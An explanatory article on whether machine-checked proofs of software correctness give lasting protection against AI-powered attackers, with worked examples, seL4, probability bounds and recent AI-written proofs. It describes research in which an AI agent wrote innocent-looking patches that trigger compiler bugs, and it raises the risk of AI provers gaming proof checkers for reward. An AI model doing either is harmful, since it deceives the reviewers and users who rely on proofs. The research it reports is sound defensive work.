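# Formal verification as a lasting defense against AI attackers: the argument and its limits

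## What is a proof of software correctness, and what is claimed for it?

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a machine checking the proof, that a program meets a specification. The specification is a precise statement of what the program must do or must never do. Researchers first tried this on operating systems in the 1970s, but for decades few working programmers used it. Interest rose sharply in 2025 and 2026, as AI systems became good at writing such proofs and at breaking into software that lacks them. Some researchers and companies now argue that proof offers a lasting defense, because if a proof rules out a certain kind of bug, attackers will never find one, however capable they are and however much searching they can do.

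### A bug, its repair and a proof

The short C program below stores a message in a buffer, a fixed-size stretch of memory (here 16 bytes). The byte right after the buffer records whether the current user is an administrator.

```c
struct { char buf[16]; char admin; } s;

void store(const char *msg, unsigned n) {
    for (unsigned i = 0; i < n; i++)
        s.buf[i] = msg[i];
}
```

The function `store` copies `n` bytes from the message into the buffer. It never checks `n` against 16, and C does not check it automatically. A 17-byte message therefore runs past the end of the buffer, and its last byte typically overwrites the administrator byte.

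The missing comparison is a bug, a mistake that makes a program behave in a way its programmers did not intend. A bug is also a vulnerability if an attacker can use it. This one is a vulnerability if messages arrive over the internet, because anyone can then send the program 17 bytes. An exploit is an input or a program that uses a vulnerability for some purpose. Here, 16 arbitrary bytes followed by a 1 would make the sender an administrator.

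Widely used programs contain mistakes about as simple as this one. Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, also came from trusting a length supplied by an outsider, although it made the program read too far, while `store` writes too far. Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof language Lean, writes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) that Heartbleed survived two years of code review and exposed the private communications of millions of people. Both `store` and the affected versions of OpenSSL lack memory safety, the property that a program never reads or writes memory outside what it was given.

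One added line repairs `store`:

```c
void store(const char *msg, unsigned n) {
    if (n > 16) return;
    for (unsigned i = 0; i < n; i++)
        s.buf[i] = msg[i];
}
```

To prove the repaired version correct, someone first has to say what "correct" means. In words: if the message has at most 16 bytes, `store` puts it at the start of the buffer and changes nothing else in memory; if the message is longer, `store` changes nothing at all. For the formula, let mem[a] be the byte at address a before the call and mem′[a] the byte there afterwards. Let b be the address of the buffer and m the address of the message. Then for every m, every n and every initial content of memory:

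- if n ≤ 16, then mem′[b+i] = mem[m+i] for each i from 0 up to n − 1, and mem′[a] = mem[a] for every other address a;
- if n > 16, then mem′[a] = mem[a] for every address a.

(The counter `i`, which is local to `store`, does not count as memory here.) The formula also needs a precondition, which is a condition the caller must guarantee. The message must consist of n readable bytes, none of them inside `s`. If the message overlapped the buffer, the loop could overwrite part of it before copying that part. The proof fails without this precondition, though few programmers would think to write it down.

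The loop is the only hard part, because it runs a different number of times for different messages. The usual tool is an invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the top of the loop. A suitable invariant here is that i ≤ n ≤ 16, the first i bytes of the buffer match the first i bytes of the message, and the rest of memory is as it was before the call.

At the start, i is 0 and the loop has copied nothing. We also know that n ≤ 16, since otherwise the function would have returned. So the invariant holds. Now suppose it holds at the top of the loop and the loop runs once more. The loop runs only if i < n, and n ≤ 16, so i < 16 and the write lands inside the buffer. One more byte now matches, nothing else has changed, and once i goes up by one the invariant holds again. The loop must end, because n − i shrinks with every pass. When it ends, i equals n, and the invariant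 with n in place of i is the first half of the specification. The second half holds because the function returns before it writes anything when n > 16.

The same argument fails for the original program, and the step where it fails shows the bug. Proving that the write lands inside the buffer requires i < 16, but we know only that i < n, and n can exceed 16.

The proof establishes functional correctness, meaning that for every input, the program's outputs and effects are those its specification allows. Buffer overflows do not appear in the specification, but their absence follows from the words "changes nothing else". Out-of-bounds writes are therefore an excluded class for this function, meaning a kind of bug that cannot occur if the proven theorem is true of the running system.

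### Who checks the proof

The steps in a proof about a real program would fill thousands of pages, and people make mistakes in them. Engineers therefore write these proofs in a formal language such as Lean or Isabelle and run a proof checker on them, a small program that accepts or rejects a proof by checking each logical step. De Moura writes in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that a checker can be written in a few thousand lines of code, and that separately written checkers can confirm one another's results.

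This arrangement means that it doesn't matter who or what wrote a proof. For that reason, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann regards proofs as one of the best uses of language models. If a model invents a false step, Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. But the checker establishes only that a theorem follows from certain definitions, which is less than people sometimes assume. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) notes that this leaves open whether those definitions describe the actual program and whether the theorem states the property that anyone wanted.

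### How testing differs

Confidence in most software comes from testing, which means running the program on a selection of inputs and looking at what happens. Fuzzing automates the selection by generating very many inputs and checking for failures. It would catch the bug in `store` almost at once, because nearly any long message triggers it, but it can miss bugs that only rare inputs trigger.

FFmpeg, a library that nearly every large video service uses, is among the most thoroughly fuzzed programs in the world. Yet Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model made by Anthropic, found a flaw in it that fuzzers and human reviewers had missed for 16 years, as Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe. FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices, and one of its tables uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice here". In a frame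 with 65,536 slices, one slice gets that number for real, and the decoder ends up writing outside its memory. Ordinary frames have a handful of slices, so a fuzzer that varies ordinary videos has next to no chance of making such a frame. (Carlini and colleagues thought this particular flaw would be hard to exploit.)

Thorough-looking tests can miss bugs in a single line. Gerwin Klein, who led the best-known verification project, gives this example in *Correct OS kernel?*:

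```c
if (x < y) z = x/y; else z = y/x;
```

Two tests, one with x = 4 and y = 2 and the other with x = 8 and y = 16, run every part of this code and pass. The program still divides by zero when x is −1 and y is 0, or when x is 0 and y is −1. Klein counts these two bugs, but there is at least one more kind. If x is the most negative integer the machine can represent and y is −1, the quotient is too large by one to fit, and C leaves the result undefined. An attempt to prove the line correct would fail even if nobody thought of these inputs, because the proof must show at each division that the divisor is not zero and that the result fits, and neither can be shown.

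Testing is still useful, and Klein defends it by pointing out that people build reliable aircraft software with it. It takes little effort, and it exercises the real program on the real machine, which a proof only models. But testing cannot cover every input. There are 2^128 different messages of exactly 16 bytes, and the proof for `store` covers all of them.

### seL4

`store` has only a handful of lines. The classic example of a proof for a program that people actually use is seL4, an operating-system kernel from Australia. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the computer. seL4 is a microkernel, meaning that its designers moved as much as they could (file systems, networking, device drivers) out of the kernel and into ordinary programs. That left 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly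 code, compared with millions of lines in Linux. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) presented what was, to their knowledge, the first proof of functional correctness for a complete, general-purpose kernel. The proof took about 20 person-years.

The proof uses the same method as the one for `store`, on a much larger scale. An abstract specification describes what the kernel does in response to each request or interrupt, and the proof shows that every step the C code can take matches a step the specification permits. For example, the specification requires only that the scheduler, which decides which program runs next, pick a program that is ready to run or else idle. The C code searches a set of queues in order of priority, and the proof shows that the result is always one of the permitted choices. The proof allows programs running on top of the kernel to do anything within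 their reach, so it covers hostile programs as well as faulty ones.

The verification team also recorded defects that the proof revealed and ordinary use had not. Before the C proof began in earnest, student projects and an effort to move the kernel to another type of processor had uncovered 16 defects. The proof uncovered 144 more. Most were typos, misread specifications, or code that nobody had updated after a change. The kernel had been running "just fine" for the students, but according to Klein, almost all of the defects found by the proof could crash it or create a security vulnerability.

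Klein lists the classes of error that the proof rules out in the proven version, including buffer overflows, the use of null pointers (references that point to nothing), the injection of foreign code into the kernel, and kernel calls that never finish. As with `store`, the absence of these errors is a by-product of functional correctness.

seL4 has since grown to between 10,000 and 12,000 lines, and on several processor types the proofs now reach the binary code that the machine executes, as Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, reports. The Chinese carmaker NIO has shipped it in electric cars since 2024.

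### What people claim

For most software, nobody attempted anything like this. Kleppmann's explanation is that the bugs were expected to cost less than the proofs that would have removed them.

AI has changed the first half of that comparison. In the spring of 2026, Carlini and colleagues ran Claude Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The runs cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old bug that let a remote attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answers ordinary internet connections. Two months later, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that the same model could turn newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours, a job that used to take weeks. This gives owners of vulnerable machines less time to install a fix.

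In a post of May 18, 2026, reproduced in EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, rejected the conclusion that secure software is becoming impossible and named AI-assisted formal verification as a major reason for optimism. In an essay published the same day, "A shallow dive into formal verification", he looks ahead to programmers writing highly optimized low-level code and proving it correct against a high-level specification, according to Kumar's summary in *AI + Formal Verification*. In June 2026 Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, used the phrase "beautifully defence-dominant". A technology is defense-dominant if growing investment by both sides leaves the defender better off.

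Companies that sell verification make even stronger claims. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* says the goal is to prove that vulnerabilities "cannot exist in the first place", and calls the process of proving a system correct "the last patch you need". Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* quotes Rob McHenry of DARPA, the US military's research agency, as arguing that formal methods combined with language models could "virtually eliminate software vulnerabilities" in critical infrastructure. Both firms have a commercial interest, which is a reason to read their wording closely.

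People make two claims for proofs of software correctness, and these need very different amounts of support. The modest claim is that a proven component, a part of a system that has a machine-checked proof, contains no bugs of certain named kinds, provided that the proof's assumptions hold. For seL4, the public document *What the Proofs Assume* lists these assumptions, which include correct hardware, correct startup code and a few hundred lines of correct assembly. The strong claim is that the whole system is secure, so that an attacker cannot get in.

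The repaired `store` can be proved correct while the system around it remains insecure. If a login page elsewhere in the same system sets the administrator byte for anyone who types the password "1234", an attacker can become an administrator even though the proof remains valid and `store` never writes past its buffer.

The team that proved seL4 correct made the modest claim and was cautious about the strong one. In *Correct OS kernel?*, Klein asks whether the team had proved the kernel secure and answers "Not yet, really", because "secure" would first need a formal definition and because security concerns the whole system, including the people who use it. Others separate the two claims less carefully. Galois, for example, makes the modest claim when it writes of eliminating "entire classes of vulnerabilities" from critical components, but closes with the strong one, calling for us to secure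 our systems "once and for all".

De Moura's *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* proposes rebuilding the critical software stack layer by layer, from cryptography and compilers up to databases. Each part would be proven against a specification it shares with its neighbors, so that the separate guarantees combine into a guarantee for the whole stack. Under this plan, the login page would also need a proof, and someone would have to write into its specification that it must not accept "1234" as a password.

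## Why would a more capable attacker gain nothing against a proven component?

The argument that a proof holds against every attacker, however capable, has three premises:

1. For all inputs and all environments in a model M, program P satisfies specification S.
2. The deployed system is an instance of M.
3. Every exploit of class C violates S.

It follows that no exploit of class C exists, so no search can find one.

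In the earlier example, P is the repaired `store` and S is the formula specifying which bytes of memory may change. M is a mathematical description of how C programs behave, plus the precondition on the message. The environment is everything `store` does not control, such as the contents of memory before the call. Let C be the class of exploits that make `store` write outside its buffer.

Suppose someone had such an exploit, a message that makes the running `store` write past the buffer. The running system is an instance of M, so M contains an input and an environment that lead to the same write. By premise 1, whatever `store` does with that input satisfies S. By premise 3, the write violates S. These cannot both be true, so the exploit does not exist.

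This derivation does not depend on the attacker's skill, budget or number of attempts. Premise 1 covers inputs that no human would think of just as it covers ordinary ones. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), a proposal for controlling advanced AI, makes the same point that no system, however intelligent, can "do what is provably impossible".

### Where the argument can fail

The derivation is valid, so the conclusion can be false only if a premise is false. A proof checker checks premise 1, but it cannot check whether a real machine matches M. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, distinguish proofs, which are deductive statements about models, from claims that a real system is secure, which are inductive and rest on observation. Their example is the row-hammer attack, in which an attacker accesses some memory cells so often that bits in neighboring cells flip. If an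 attacker changed the administrator byte next to the buffer this way, the theorem about `store` would still be true, but the real machine would not be an instance of M, because in M a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it.

Premise 3 does not require a list of every technique for code injection, in which an attacker gets a program to run code of the attacker's choosing, as the blog post *subversion resistance for free from formal verification* explains. Suppose an internet service adds positive numbers, and its specification requires only that every output be positive. Anyone who could run arbitrary code inside the service could make it output zero, which violates the specification. A proof that the service meets this specification therefore rules out code injection, including by techniques not yet invented.

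The same reasoning doesn't cover an attacker who gains only partial control. An attacker who made the service answer 7 to every request would stay within the specification. Ruling that out takes a stronger specification that requires every output to be the correct sum. So whether premise 3 holds for a given class of exploits depends on what the specification says, and real specifications take a long time to read. According to Murray and van Oorschot, Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it.

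The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* describes gaps between the properties people want and the specification, between the specification and the implementation, and between the implementation and reality. Premise 1 closes only the second gap. That still helps a lot, because defenders no longer have to search the code for mistakes. Klein and colleagues write that anyone attacking the properties they proved of seL4 would have to look in the assumptions.

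### Do undecidability results rule out such proofs?

Some people object that mathematics puts premise 1 out of reach. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. No algorithm can do this correctly for every program and input. Computer Things' *Turing kicked us out of Heaven* (2023) describes the usual reason, which is that for any proposed halt detector, one can construct a program on which it gives the wrong answer. Rice's theorem extends the result to every nontrivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack.

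*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* describes a related result that sounds even worse for security. No algorithm can decide, for every program, set of starting states and target state, whether the program ever reaches the target, such as a state in which an attacker has become administrator. One forum post on software security is accordingly titled *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*.

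But these theorems rule out only a single procedure that works for all programs, not a proof about one particular program. We can prove that the loop in `store` halts by observing that n − i shrinks with every pass, and Klein and colleagues proved that every call to the seL4 kernel ends. In the comments under the forum post, its author agrees that software could come with proofs of many, or even all, of the security properties people want.

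Some programs are hard to prove correct. If a program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and crashes only if it finds one, then proving that it never crashes requires proving Goldbach's conjecture. But engineers can choose not to write programs like that. The seL4 team designed its kernel so that a proof would be feasible. It disabled interrupts while the kernel runs, except at a few chosen points, so that the team did not have to reason about events that overlap in time. It also moved decisions about memory allocation out of the kernel and into other programs, so that the team had to prove only that the kernel's mechanism works, not that those decisions make sense.

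Another option is to design a programming language in which every program has the desired property. Rice's theorem then does not apply, because a property that all programs share is trivial (*Do Expressive Programming Languages Always Have Undefined Behavior?*).

If engineers cannot find a proof, they can rewrite the program until they find one. Undecidability means that some safe programs can never be proven safe, but it does not allow an unsafe program to be proven safe.

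Tegmark and Omohundro also argue the converse, that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, because a computer has only finitely many states. This is right in principle, since either some sequence of inputs leads to a bad state or a complete list of the reachable states proves that none does. In practice, the list may be far too long to write down, and failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists. Unproven software may well be free of exploitable bugs, but its owners cannot be sure.

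### The search in numbers

Suppose an unproven program has exploitable bugs, and each attempt to exploit one succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Unless p is exactly zero, this tends to 1 as n grows. Take p to be one in a million, a figure chosen only for illustration. A million attempts then succeed with a probability of about 63%, and ten million with about 99.995%. (Real attempts are not independent, because a model that has missed a bug once will probably miss it again. The true probability therefore rises more slowly.)

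A more capable attacker has a higher probability p of succeeding on each attempt. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview can combine several vulnerabilities into a complete attack. As long as p stays small, raising it tenfold has almost the same effect as making ten times as many attempts.

To keep an attacker's chance of success at 1% over ten million attempts, defenders would need a p of about one in a billion, which is impractical to demonstrate by testing. Aircraft engineers face a similar requirement for the worst kinds of failure, a rate of one in a billion per flight hour. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) cites a calculation that a test campaign to demonstrate such a rate could take 114,000 years. Running an AI attacker against one's own code and seeing it fail isn't conclusive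 either. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) argues that exploits often depend on rare paths through a program, such as error handling or precise timing, and that an attacker that finds no exploit has often just not reached those paths.

For proven code, the relevant formula comes from Rushby, who calls software perfect if it never fails, however long it runs. By the law of total probability,

P(fails) = P(fails | perfect) × P(perfect) + P(fails | imperfect) × P(imperfect).

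The first term is zero, since perfect software does not fail. The second is at most P(imperfect), so the probability of failure is also at most P(imperfect). Rushby considers inputs that arrive by chance, for which it is very pessimistic to assume that imperfect software always fails. The assumption is much closer to the truth against an attacker who searches for an input that makes the software fail.

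The same reasoning applies to the three premises. Let q be the probability that at least one of them is false in a way an attacker could exploit, and let p now be the chance that a single attempt succeeds if so. Then n attempts succeed with probability

q × (1 − (1 − p)^n),

which tends to q as n grows. If q is 1%, the attacker's chance never exceeds 1%, even after a trillion attempts.

More search does not raise q, because q measures the defender's uncertainty about the system, and an attacker's attempts don't change whether the processor matches the model. If all three premises are true, greater capability gains the attacker nothing. If one is false, a more capable attacker is more likely to find it, so capability helps much as it does against ordinary software. The defender doesn't know for certain which is the case.

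The value of q also depends on what the attacker can physically do. seL4's proofs assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware. An attacker who can open the computer can make this assumption false, rather than having to discover that it already is.

### Proofs, patches and mitigations

A patch removes one bug, while a mitigation leaves bugs in place but makes them harder to exploit. For example, address-space layout randomization loads a program's code at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker who has overflowed a buffer does not know where to find the code to run next.

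The table compares these measures for an imaginary program with 100 bugs, all equally easy to exploit, and a total p of one in a million. The patch removes one bug, and the mitigation makes each attempt a thousand times less likely to succeed. For the proof, q is 1%, and if a premise is false, each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of exploiting it.

| Defense | 1 million attempts | 10 million attempts | 10 billion attempts |
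|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 99.995% | almost 100% |
| Patch for one bug | 62.8% | 99.995% | almost 100% |
| Mitigation | 0.1% | 1.0% | 99.995% |
| Proof | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

At a million attempts the mitigation does better than the proof, and at ten million they are about equal. The proof does much better only when attackers can make far more attempts than that. The crossing point depends on the invented numbers, but enough attempts will make up for any fixed reduction in p. Attackers also find ways around mitigations. As defenses against buffer overflows improved, attackers learned to combine fragments of a program's own code instead of supplying their own (return-oriented programming). Mitigations remain useful alongside a proof, since they may slow down an attacker who has found a false premise.

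Repeated patching does make software more secure if defenders find bugs fast enough. Galois reports that Mozilla used Claude Mythos and other models to fix 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, more than in the previous 15 months combined. Galois, which sells verification, finds this alarming because attackers can use such models too. The figure could also mean that Firefox is running out of bugs that models can find, but no one can tell from the number of fixes alone how many bugs are left.

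Patches can also go wrong. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a paper on defenses for AI systems, warns that an update may fail to remove the flaw it was meant to fix or undo an earlier repair. A proof avoids both problems for the bugs it covers.

A proof also doesn't weaken over time. Rushby notes that software, unlike an engine part, does not age. It fails when circumstances trigger faults that were there from the start. If a proof's premises still hold ten years later, an attacker with far better tools will have no more success against the same code.

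The guarantee applies only to the code that was proven, however. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* promises the absence of buffer overflows and similar errors only for "verified configurations" of the kernel. The original proof covered a single-processor version, and *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists the multi-core version as still unverified. The same essay notes that engineers must verify every new feature, and that a new feature can break existing proofs.

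Engineers can at least detect such a break automatically. Amazon maintains what *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) calls "continuous proofs" of s2n, its library for encrypted internet connections. If someone changed the check in `store` from `n > 16` to `n > 17`, the step that needs i < 16 would fail and the proof checker would reject the old proof, but someone has to run the checker before releasing the new version.

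## What must a proof cover before it can be called complete?

A proof protects a running system only if the system behaves like the model in the proof. The proof about `store` treats C as though a machine ran it directly. In practice, a compiler translates the C into machine code, which runs together with library code, on an operating system, on a processor. Engineers can stop a proof at any of these layers. Everything below that point joins the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to apply in practice. The trusted base always includes the specification and the proof checker.

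### From the design to the processor

Some proofs cover only the design of an algorithm or a network protocol and assume that programmers implemented it faithfully. Having an AI system write the formal model from the code does not guarantee that the model matches the code. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude to model how Etcd, a distributed database, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned what amounted to the published model of the general algorithm, Raft. This model passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In these tests, formal models by leading AI systems scored near 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the real code.

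Another approach is to rewrite the program in a proof language and prove the new version correct. Slides by de Moura describe how a general-purpose AI did this with zlib, a compression library written in C. It converted zlib to Lean and proved that decompression recovers the original data if the data is smaller than one gigabyte. The theorem is strong, but it applies only to the Lean version, so it gives no guarantee for computers that run the C version.

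A source-level proof covers the code that programmers compile. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, had AI agents prove 22 theorems about functions in liblzma, the library that unpacks .xz files. The theorems are about Clight, a simplified form of C with a precise mathematical meaning. They guarantee memory safety as long as callers meet the stated preconditions and the unproven functions nearby satisfy their contracts. They also guarantee that if a function returns, its result matches a model, but they don't guarantee that it returns. The theorems assume that the compiler translates the code correctly.

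The assumption that the compiler is correct is sometimes false. LLVM is the software that turns Rust and many other languages into machine code. Between July 2024 and September 2026, its developers fixed at least 124 miscompilations (bugs that make a compiler emit wrong code) that could plausibly affect Rust programs, according to *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026). The paper examines what such bugs do to zero-knowledge virtual machines, which let one party convince another that a program ran correctly on certain inputs without the other having to rerun it. A proof from one of these machines covers a single run, whereas formal verification covers all inputs. But the single-run proof also depends on the compiler, because it is about the compiled program and not the source.

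The compiler bugs did little harm by accident, but they were more dangerous when someone triggered them deliberately. Tan and colleagues built 13 existing programs with buggy and with repaired compilers. The two results were identical byte for byte in 447 of 552 cases, and in the others they behaved the same on every input tried. The team also asked an AI agent to write patches that look like ordinary optimizations, leave the behavior of the source code unchanged and trigger a known compiler bug. The agent succeeded in 11 of 20 projects, at a cost of about $40 per project.

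One of its patches was for a photo editor. The patch adds a faster way to make small changes in brightness and should leave a change of −128 to the old code. 8-bit numbers run from −128 to 127, so negating −128 gives −128 again, and the patch uses this to recognize −128. The buggy version of LLVM wrongly assumes that this cannot happen and skips the check. The editor then returns the original picture as if it had been darkened. A reviewer could still write a valid proof that the patch is correct at source level.

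Verifiers can remove the compiler from the trusted base in two ways. One is to prove the compiler correct, as researchers did for the C compiler CompCert by showing that it translates each construct of the language correctly. The other is to check the output of an ordinary compiler, as the seL4 team did. Software translates the kernel binary into mathematical functions, using a formal model of the processor's instructions. Automatic solvers then show, function by function, that the binary does only what the C code allows. Because this check starts from the binary, it fails if the compiler makes a mistake, regardless of how the compiler works.

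According to seL4's published list of assumptions, its proofs assume that the assembly code is correct and that the startup code leaves the kernel in a correct initial state. They also leave out most cache management and assume that the kernel does it properly. A network card may be able to write to memory without going through the processor, and a hostile driver could use it to overwrite the kernel. Users of seL4 must therefore block such access or trust the driver.

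An application that runs on an operating system depends on more underlying software than a kernel does, including libraries for jobs as simple as comparing two strings. *The Prover Is the Judge* describes a common compromise for code that is hard to model, such as network connections. Engineers wrap the code in a function with a stated contract, and the prover checks that the rest of the program uses the function according to that contract. The prover does not check the code inside the wrapper, so the proof assumes that this code meets the contract.

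A program relies on the operating system whenever it asks for memory or reads a file, so a model has to specify how the operating system might respond. A proof that allows for every response, including a refusal, covers more than one that assumes the request succeeds. The processor is the lowest layer, and the model describes it instruction by instruction. A theorem about machine code assumes that the real chip behaves as described.

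The effect on an attacker's chances is easy to bound. Earlier, q stood for the probability that some premise is false in a way an attacker could exploit. If the trusted base has k parts, and part i is wrong in such a way with probability qᵢ, then

q ≤ q₁ + q₂ + … + qₖ.

If each of seven parts has a 1% chance of failing (invented numbers), the chance q that at least one fails is at most the sum of those chances, 7%, and about 6.8% if the parts fail independently. Verifying the binary removes the compiler's term from the sum. A longer proof doesn't increase the sum, but a longer specification does, because people have to get the specification right.

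### Anthropic and Theorem: 239 programs that do not crash

Three projects published proofs about machine code in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) introduces the broadest of them, which Anthropic carried out with the verification company Theorem. The two companies reused tests to avoid writing specifications. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs fuzzers on open-source libraries, using harnesses that developers have written. A harness is a short program that feeds generated bytes to a library's functions, and it already contains the simple standard of correctness that the program must not crash.

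The pipeline in *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compiles a harness and its library into one program for RISC-V, an instruction set much simpler than Intel's. During compilation it adds checks that turn an invalid memory access into a crash, so a proof of "no crash" also covers memory safety. It mechanically generates the theorem to be proved from this program and Theorem's models of RISC-V and Linux. Claude then writes a proof in Rocq, a proof language like Lean, and Rocq's checker accepts or rejects it.

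The theorem states that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, with no memory-safety violation or failed assertion. This holds for every result the modeled operating system might return and every way it might lay out memory. Some harnesses test for more than crashes, for example by compressing data, decompressing it and asserting that the result equals the original. The theorem covers those assertions too.

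Anthropic and Theorem proved such theorems for 239 harnesses in 123 libraries. A typical proof is 600,000 lines long for a program of 18,000 instructions, and the proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs, some of which appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. When it found one, it repaired the library and the pipeline generated a new theorem about the repaired version, so the proof does not cover the old version.

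The proofs assume that the models of RISC-V and Linux are correct, and that Rocq and the machine it runs on work correctly. They cover only single-threaded programs that include all their library code in one file and have a fixed memory budget, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports. The work does not rule out other bugs in the libraries, and Anthropic could not prove some targets, though it published their specifications.

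Anthropic also acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them to glibc, the usual C library on Linux, when the program starts. These people run a different binary from the proven one. The proof is still good evidence that the source code is free of memory errors on the paths it covers, but it applies to their machines only if their own compiler and libraries work correctly.

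A harness also uses a library in one particular way. Lim and colleagues show this with a small library that reads data in pieces. Each request should stop at the end of the data, but the library mistakenly limits a request's length to the total size of the data instead of the amount left. Suppose there are 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 of them twice. The second request starts at byte 40, where only 24 remain, but the library still copies 40 and reads 16 bytes past the end, which is the same kind of mistake as Heartbleed. The harness for this library makes only one request. In their account, the pipeline proves that the harness never crashes, even though the library still contains the bug.

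Their remedy is a different kind of harness, which treats its input as a list of calls and runs any sequence the library's rules permit. A proof about it would cover every program that follows the rules. Lim and colleagues have released such harnesses for 29 libraries as open challenges. They are harder to prove because the proof must handle call sequences of any length and any state the library keeps between calls.

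### AlphaProof Code: Signal's security properties

Google DeepMind aimed at a more demanding specification, on less code. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of libsignal, the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. One is forward secrecy: someone who steals a user's keys today still cannot read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security: a conversation can become secure again after such a theft. Researchers can prove properties like these about a protocol on paper, but according to Chaudhuri and colleagues, nobody had connected them to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation before.

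AlphaProof Code's proofs are about machine code for AArch64, the instruction set of most phones. De Moura's slides instead set out a plan to verify Signal by translating its Rust source into Lean. That kind of proof applies to the running program only if the translation and the Rust compiler are correct, and AlphaProof Code doesn't need either assumption.

Chaudhuri and colleagues count about 6.5 million lines of proof, while *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, the announcement by Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), reports over three million. The difference hardly matters, since nobody has to read the proof. It matters more that people review the specifications and the description of AArch64, about 26,000 lines in total, because Lean will not detect the error if those lines are wrong. By the larger count, that is one line for every 250 lines of proof, but 26,000 lines of dense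 formal definitions are still a lot to review. The description of AArch64, at least, needs reviewing only once, and other projects can reuse it.

According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the theorem covers a small command-line program linked with libsignal, which sets up a session between two people and exchanges messages. It does not cover the Signal app itself, and it leaves out group chats, the app's screens and key generation. If a phone produced predictable keys, an eavesdropper could guess them and read everything, even though every theorem remained true.

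The proofs also assume that the underlying cryptographic operations are as hard to break as cryptographers believe. Most of the proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers. A separate proof covers the secrecy of the initial handshake against an attacker with a future quantum computer, but it treats encryption as an idealized operation.

### Zellic and V12: a whole process on x86

Most servers and many personal computers use x86 processors, whose instruction set is far more complicated than RISC-V. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes what may be the first published proof about a complete Linux process on x86 that uses glibc. The proof covers the program from the moment Linux starts it until it exits, including reading input, writing output and allocating memory.

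Much of the difficulty comes from code the programmer didn't write. Before the main part of a simple C program begins, glibc executes about ten times as many distinct instructions on x86 as musl, a simpler C library, does on RISC-V. glibc's startup code also compares strings. The string comparison function in musl compiles to 14 RISC-V instructions, 4 of them branches, while the version glibc selected on the test machine has 316 instructions, 45 of them jumps. glibc might select a different version on another processor, so the proof assumes the specific processor model of the developers' virtual machine.

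The theorem also assumes that Linux grants the program's requests for memory and that nothing outside the process interferes with it. Under these assumptions, every run that reaches the main part of the program ends in a specified way. A run may crash during startup, but the theorem limits what it can do before then, including what it can write to the output. Leip calls the release a research preview. It covers far less software than the 123 libraries, but it shows that proofs can cover the usual kind of processor and the usual C library.

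Leip works with machine code to make the trusted base smaller. Instructions are simpler to describe than the rules of a language like C, no compiler has to be trusted, and one model covers programs in every language. The proofs are longer, but that matters less when a machine writes them.

### Can a false proof get past the checker?

When AI systems write millions of lines of proof, nobody reads them, and training may reward the systems for getting proofs accepted. The checker therefore has to reject invalid proofs even if a system tries every possible way to get them accepted.

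A checker is sound if it accepts a proof only when the theorem really follows from the axioms. A single exception means that none of its results can be trusted, because any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Someone who can get a proof of 0 = 1 accepted can also "prove" that `store` is correct without its length check.

Kleppmann considers it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker, because checkers are small and themselves verified. That is a little too optimistic, since not every checker in use has been fully verified. Rocq's developers keep a public list of critical bugs found in its checker, and some of those bugs made it possible to prove a contradiction.

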